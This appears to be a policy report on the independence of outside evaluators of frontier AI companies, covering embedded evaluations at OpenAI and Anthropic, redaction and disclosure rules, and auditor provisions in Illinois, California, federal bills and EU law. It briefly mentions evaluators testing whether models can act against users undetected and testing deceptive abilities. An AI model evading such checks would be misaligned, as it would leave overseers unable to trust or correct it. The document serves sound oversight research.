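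Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's messages on Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx thought interviews mattered because employees point out what evaluators have missed.

Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm it.

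OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen. It said assessors may ask to speak to more people and have a way to get statements from OpenAI about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was granting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools, choosing the ones that matter most for its key safety claims.

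A rule about confirming what employees say also has a sensible purpose, because a casual remark may be wrong or misunderstood. The problem is that the company does the confirming. The Hamaoka case shows the harm such rules could do, since Japan's regulator learned of the manipulated earthquake data only from a whistleblower. If someone in a similar position at OpenAI approached Apollo without prior approval, Apollo would have to tell OpenAI before having a serious conversation. That person could still go to a government agency, but would have to know that the problem was serious enough to justify it.

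Fear of dismissal may also make employees cautious. OpenAI has dismissed researchers over allegations, which the researchers dispute, that they shared information with METR. Whoever is right, colleagues who saw this happen will probably think harder before speaking to an evaluator, even one OpenAI has invited in. Companies need to be able to punish leaks. But when the same company decides what counts as a leak and which conversations with evaluators it allows, employees have no safe way to find out in advance what they are allowed to say.

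On 4 December Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo might now be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Researchers at Nightingale also thought the limits could prevent a definitive finding. An inconclusive result may still be useful if readers understand that it reflects missing access, but people who see only that Apollo spent four months inside OpenAI and reported no serious problem could easily mistake that for evidence that the models are safe.

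### Evaluators can now describe their own limits

Apollo could make that complaint because its agreement lets it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency". Transluce has similar rights and will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

These rights are new. The sample contracts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) treated both the agreement's terms and the evaluator's work as confidential, and they required OpenAI's written approval for any publication. An evaluator given too little access might therefore have been unable to say so. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that payment never depended on the results.

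The redaction terms have also improved. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. The two reasons can be hard to separate. For example, evidence that a secret new training method makes models deceptive would be both confidential and unfavourable.

Evaluators may also have to delay publishing what they find. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that included time to fix problems before findings are published. This is good practice for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it makes less sense for a judgement that a model is not ready for release, because the company might release the model before the public hears the warning.

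### What METR found inside Anthropic

The first large product of embedding appeared on 5 November, when METR published its attempt to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own development of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, starting about a month before Amodei's pledge. They put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI.

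METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main estimate, from an index that combines many benchmarks, was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

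Anthropic had described the trend more cautiously in August, when it told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version of that report, in which Anthropic expressed more doubt. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, and that it said the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

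METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out the same day, agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

This is the best evidence so far that embedding can work. An outsider without access to the private report could not have noticed the difference in wording, and METR publicly disagreed with its host after eleven weeks in its offices. But eleven weeks is too short to show what will happen after several years. METR's people already had social ties with the companies when they arrived, and embedding will add daily contact, which Kwak describes as one of the main channels of influence in cultural capture. With so few qualified evaluators, METR would also struggle to rotate its staff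 the way the NRC does.

### Is it enough to say that something is missing?

METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was trying to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. In its October announcement, Anthropic had said it was not publishing everything because malicious actors could use some of the information and because details of computing power and training are commercially sensitive.

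The reason for the redactions is plausible, and arguably also a safety reason. If the danger is that AI development is moving too fast, a report that taught every competitor how to speed up would make it worse. Anthropic also let METR state its highest-level conclusions freely, disclose the redactions, and list the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Defenders could argue that this gives readers what they need, because they learn the conclusion, know that something is missing, and have an independent group's word on whether it matters.

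This argument relies partly on the company wanting to avoid suspicion. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why a seller who can prove a product's quality gains little by staying silent: buyers will assume the worst. By the same logic, a company that knows METR will announce every redaction should redact as little as possible.

The logic fails when the company has an innocent reason for silence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the hidden evidence is more worrying than the published report, and that the company would redact worrying evidence 90% of the time. If it would redact harmless evidence only 5% of the time, then news of a redaction should raise the reader's estimate to

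0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.04) = 82%.

If the company would also redact harmless evidence 60% of the time, because it is full of trade secrets, the estimate becomes

0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.48) = 27%.

The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why redactions raise little suspicion when a company has many real secrets. Readers of METR's report cannot tell from the redactions alone whether to worry.

Outside researchers have to rely on METR's judgement of the evidence Anthropic redacted. That would be enough if the evidence were a simple fact, such as whether a monitoring system was switched on. But METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. The published evidence shows how much interpretation can matter. When METR included models from every developer in its calculation, the speed-up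 was 1.4 instead of 1.9. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Outside researchers can examine both explanations and suggest others, but they cannot do this for the redacted evidence.

An economist or a nuclear inspector might interpret the same evidence differently from METR, which helped design the kind of safety policy it now uses to judge Anthropic. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests matter alongside access. People outside Anthropic and METR cannot repeat the analysis because they cannot see the data.

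The right to disclose redactions is a valuable safeguard against secret censorship, but it does not replace publishing the evidence. METR could not always use this right fully, because some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

Showing the full report to someone else would help. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also bring it disputes over access or redactions. Unlike the public, the committee can question managers with the evidence in front of it. But it belongs to the foundation that oversees OpenAI, so it is closer to a company's audit committee than to an outside regulator.

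The Forum's proposed time limit would address Anthropic's stated reason more directly. Information that would help a rival today may be common knowledge in two years, and readers could then check whether METR had interpreted it fairly. One of the sample contracts that OpenAI published in 2025 already ended confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. That exception would need to be narrow, since a company could probably call most of what Anthropic removed a trade secret.

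## What independence do the new AI laws require?

Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI work there with the companies' permission. American states have begun to pass laws that provide for auditors of AI companies, and Congress is considering a federal version. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys these measures as they stood in October. California, Connecticut, Illinois and Virginia had passed laws by then, though Virginia's only commissions a study. Only Illinois requires companies to be audited.

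### Illinois requires an audit but does not license the auditor

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, became law in July 2026. It covers companies that earned over $500 million in the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Starting in 2028, each company must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the otherwise similar laws in California and New York do not require such audits.

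The Act has two rules to keep auditors independent. A company may not hire an auditor if either "has a financial interest in the other party", and it may not make payment depend on the results. The Act does not define a financial interest. Owning shares would surely count, but a large commercial partnership such as Accenture's with Anthropic might not. The ban on financial interests also seems to apply to the audit firm but not to its staff. If an individual auditor holds shares in the company, the report must disclose the conflict, but the Act does not require her to step aside.

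The company chooses the auditor and can pick a different one the next year if it dislikes the report. No state body licenses auditors or re-checks their work. The Act gives auditors more access than OpenAI's pilots give evaluators, since auditors have a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may still restrict note-taking and make auditors read documents on its premises.

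The audit has a narrow scope. Each company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but the company sets its own thresholds. An auditor could therefore give a good report to a company that followed its own lax rules.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and explain its redactions as far as it can without revealing the protected information. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get only a redacted copy. Another part of the Act exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators may have expected officials to see them. But the audit provisions don't give officials a right to an unredacted copy.

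If the audit shows that a company broke its own framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties are small for companies of this size, and the Act does not let the state stop a release.

The Act protects safety staff who report dangers to state or federal officials, their superiors, or colleagues with authority to investigate. It does not list auditors among these recipients. An employee who tells the auditor about a hidden problem may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, although the auditor is the outsider best placed to use the information.

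### California sets standards for auditors nobody has to hire

California's governor signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", as long as the payment does not depend on the results. It must also have "no operational or management dependence on the party being assessed".

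No company has to hire an IVO, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. The agency must convene working groups that include AI company engineers and AI safety experts. Officials need that expertise, but this arrangement means the industry will help write the criteria for its own inspectors.

An earlier version of SB 813 would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met an accredited private body's standards. Under the final version, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the outcome. This weakens developers' incentive to look for a lenient verifier, because a favorable audit gives them less legal protection.

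The second law regulates auditors more closely. From 2029, anyone selling audits of compliance with the state's AI laws must register. Auditors must also turn down work if a "financial, business, employment, or other interest or relationship" is likely to compromise their independence (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). This is broader than the Illinois rule and would probably cover a large commercial partnership. A reasonable audit fee does not count as such an interest.

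AB 1405 also bars auditors from reviewing their own earlier work. They may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the past 12 months, had a material role in its subject as an employee of the company. They also may not seek or negotiate a job with the company while working on the audit.

Earlier versions would have barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it, but legislators dropped this cooling-off period. An auditor can now accept a job the day after she finishes. The ban on negotiating during the audit covers explicit talks but not the hope of a job, and that hope may have been enough to sway the patent examiners.

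The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence standards if they follow their own profession's rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This avoids regulating the same firms twice, but it lets the accounting profession set the independence standard for some of the largest potential auditors.

The audit report goes to the company, which does not have to publish it. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, sees the two laws as groundwork for compulsory audits and expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit" (MLex, 2026).

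Connecticut's HB 5222 creates a pilot programme in which the Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs and a policy institute must evaluate the results (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Kalkar and colleagues report that companies verified by these IVOs can use the verification as supporting evidence in civil cases. The pilot could provide the first direct evidence of how licensed verifiers behave, if the evaluation checks the verifiers' findings as well as counting them.

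### The federal bills would license verifiers

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. As Kalkar and colleagues describe it, IVOs licensed by CAISI would audit frontier developers twice a year. IVOs could be sued only for wilful misconduct, which would remove one of the main penalties for a careless report. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the industry objected to the audits.

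The same two legislators introduced a successor in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House referred it to committees on 23 July. In October, Kalkar and colleagues still listed it only as introduced. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

The bill would require two levels of checking. Developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue would need yearly audits, under independence rules copied almost word for word from Illinois. Those that spent at least $10 billion and had more than $5 billion in revenue would also have to hire a licensed IVO, which would report at least every six months and cover the company's internal use of its models.

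Unlike the Illinois auditor, the IVO would judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough. The bill defines an acceptable level of safety as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This definition gives verifiers a public standard, which earlier evaluators lacked, but it also requires them to estimate the benefits, and the company will have the most optimistic figures.

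To get a licence, an IVO must have "demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry". The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules, including rules on disclosing funding. Three other provisions would help independence more directly:

- The IVO must send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company cannot negotiate over a draft that officials never see.
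- The report must describe any material limit on the IVO's access.
- An IVO loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company ignored.

The last rule gives IVOs a reason to report problems. It could also encourage them to pad their reports with warnings to protect themselves, and it works only if someone discovers the failure.

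According to BillTrack50, the Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill would override state laws on auditing AI developers, which would probably include most of the Illinois law. An under secretary whom the Commerce Secretary appoints would license verifiers. The bill would therefore place licensing inside a department that promotes the industry, as Japan did with its nuclear regulator, NISA.

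### Europe can appoint its own evaluators

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits signatories to bring in qualified independent external evaluators for models that pose systemic risk. A company can skip this step if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. Companies appoint their own evaluators. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act.

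The AI Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model or appoint outside experts to do it, including members of the scientific panel that advises the AI Office. The Act requires panel members to show "independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models", publish a declaration of interests and take instructions from nobody. The panel can also alert the AI Office when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and the Commission can then investigate.

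Here the company does not choose the evaluator or pay her directly. But the Commission decides whether to investigate, and it must find experts who understand frontier models and have no ties to the few companies that build them.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act (bill), largest developers | EU, Commission's own evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who licenses the auditor | Nobody | A state agency designates IVOs and registers auditors | Commerce Department | Commission appoints experts |
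| Who chooses | Company | Company, if it wants an audit | Company, from licensed IVOs | Commission |
| Who pays | Company | Company | Company | Commission |
| Ties barred | Financial interest in either direction; pay tied to results | Interests likely to impair independence; job talks during the audit; recent employees auditing their old work | Conflicts that Commerce will define | Dependence on any AI provider |
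| What is published | Summary and redacted report | Auditors' details, but no audit report | Redacted yearly audit; the IVO reports to the government and company together | Experts' interests, but not necessarily the evaluation |
| What follows a bad finding | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Nothing automatic | Recommended fixes; possible suspension for imminent catastrophic risk | Commission can demand fixes, restrict or withdraw the model, or impose fines |

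### The case for licensed private verifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments set safety outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. AI developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published by AI Frontiers and the research group LawAI, summarises the argument for this system. Legislators understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and detailed rules go out of date quickly. Private regulators would be closer to the technology, and competition would push them to improve their methods. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a similar system, and the nonprofit Fathom has turned it into model legislation.

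In Hadfield's scheme, the government regulates the regulators. If a verifier's clients have too many accidents, it loses its licence. That could work well for common, measurable harms such as fraud or software faults, because officials could compare verifiers' records every year. It works poorly for catastrophes, because a lenient verifier and a strict one may both have perfect records for ten years, while the lenient one may win more clients.

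AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, the arrangement that produced false readings in Gujarat. Kalkar and colleagues point to banks that took securities to another rating agency if the first would not give them its top rating.

Shopping around helps a company even if every verifier is honest. Suppose that each of five verifiers has a 30% chance of clearing a borderline model, and that their judgements are independent. A company that can quietly try them in turn will find one that clears the model with probability

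1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ = 83%.

If someone else assigned the verifier, the probability would be 30%. A company gains less from shopping for a verifier when verifiers tend to agree, and it gains nothing if it cannot hide the first refusal. The FRONTIER Act would block this kind of shopping by requiring every report to go straight to the government. But a company could still choose a verifier known for leniency before any assessment began.

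To protect auditors' independence, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors disclose financial relationships, that standard terms prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and that people moving in either direction between auditing and industry observe cooling-off periods. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies, and propose an oversight body, like the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

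The contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who might carry out such audits and could benefit from a market for them. But most of the safeguards would make their work harder. California requires a cooling-off period for recent employees who become auditors, but not for auditors who become employees. Illinois requires no cooling-off period.

Kalkar and colleagues endorse an earlier recommendation that people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family hold direct equity in it. This rule is stricter than requiring disclosure and would close the gap that Illinois left for individual auditors. Kalkar and colleagues would also bar IVOs from selling advice to the companies they evaluate.

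### A pooled fund that assigns verifiers

Kalkar and colleagues would no longer let companies choose their verifiers. Every covered company would pay a compulsory fee into a fund in advance, on a sliding scale. An administrator that neither the companies nor the IVOs help to govern would choose and pay a verifier for each evaluation. IVOs would bid by submitting a plan of the tests they would run and the access they would need. A committee would first reject technically weak bids, then compare costs among the rest.

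The company could object to a verifier that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but could not pick a replacement. The verifier would be paid for completing agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original verifier could block. An arbitrator would settle disputes over access, and the verifier could return a finding of "insufficient evidence", so a company would gain less by withholding information.

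Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about online content, but the board still depends on Meta to add money when the trust runs low. A legal duty to pay, like the levy that funds the PCAOB, would remove that dependence. From January 2027, Illinois will charge large AI developers fees to cover the cost of running its AI law, and a state could extend such fees to pay for audits.

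The strongest objection to assigning testers at random is that frontier AI, unlike Gujarat, has too few qualified testers. Kalkar and colleagues themselves cite a warning that evaluators and company staff share social networks and ideas about risk. If all the qualified groups come from the same circle, choosing among them at random will not bring in a different outlook.

Kalkar and colleagues would spend part of the fund on training and new entrants, which could ease the shortage after some years. Until then, assignment would still stop companies from rewarding leniency but would do little about shared blind spots. It would also give the fund's administrator considerable power, so the administrator's independence from the government would need protecting.

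### Insurers that bear the loss

The AI Frontiers essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. A verifier that wrongly calls a model safe may lose some reputation, but an insurer that does so pays claims from its own capital. The insurer therefore has a financial reason to investigate the developer, charge more for dangerous practices and refuse cover if the risk is too high. Developers could still shop for a cheap policy, but an insurer that attracted business by ignoring risk would expect to lose money.

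The strongest objection is that an insurer's incentive stops at the limit of the policy. If an accident has probability p, causes damage D and the policy pays at most L, the insurer's expected loss is

p × min(D, L).

If an accident that does $100 billion of damage has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the expected harm is $100 million a year. An insurer with a policy limit of $1 billion expects to pay only $1 million a year, and will invest in prevention based on that smaller amount. The insurer would also have to set a price without any past accidents of this kind to learn from, and the calculation leaves out harms that no court could trace to a particular developer.

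Higher limits would help, but only if insurers are willing to offer them. Brundage and colleagues report that insurers have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies, and urge governments to settle these requests quickly. Nuclear power is a mixed precedent. American reactor owners must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, but Congress capped their total liability because private insurance alone could not cover the worst case. Insurance therefore looks better suited to frequent, moderate harms than to the catastrophes that the Illinois and federal measures target.

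### An industry body with a public majority

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that the United States create a standards body for frontier AI, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers fund and the SEC supervises. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) examines the plan. Under the plan, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for releasing a model in the United States. Three days after Hassabis's proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan.

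Unlike IVOs, the body could build up staff and equipment and would not compete for clients, because it would be a single tester with steady funding. FINRA's rules also require public members to outnumber industry members on its board.

But a public majority does not guarantee that a board will stay focused on public priorities. Nguyen and colleagues describe "composition drift", in which public members' conflicts of interest change over time and shift the board's attention elsewhere. On an AI board, a former executive or a professor with company funding might count as a public member. The industry would also supply the money and much of the expertise, so even members with no ties to it could depend on it for information. And if one body does all the testing, nobody else is likely to catch its mistakes.

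Stigler's theory raises another concern, that a body the largest companies helped to design might protect them from rivals while appearing to restrain them, because they could bear a 30-day test more easily than new competitors could.

Nguyen and colleagues would keep the idea but divide the work. Only money from outside the industry would pay for writing the standards, companies would fund shared testing tools, and institutions such as the research organisation RAND and the civil-liberties group Center for Democracy and Technology would evaluate the models. Companies would commit funding and access together for several years, including access to models they use only internally, so they could not quietly withdraw either. This would protect the evaluators from a sudden loss of support, but the companies would still be negotiating the next agreement as the current one ran out.
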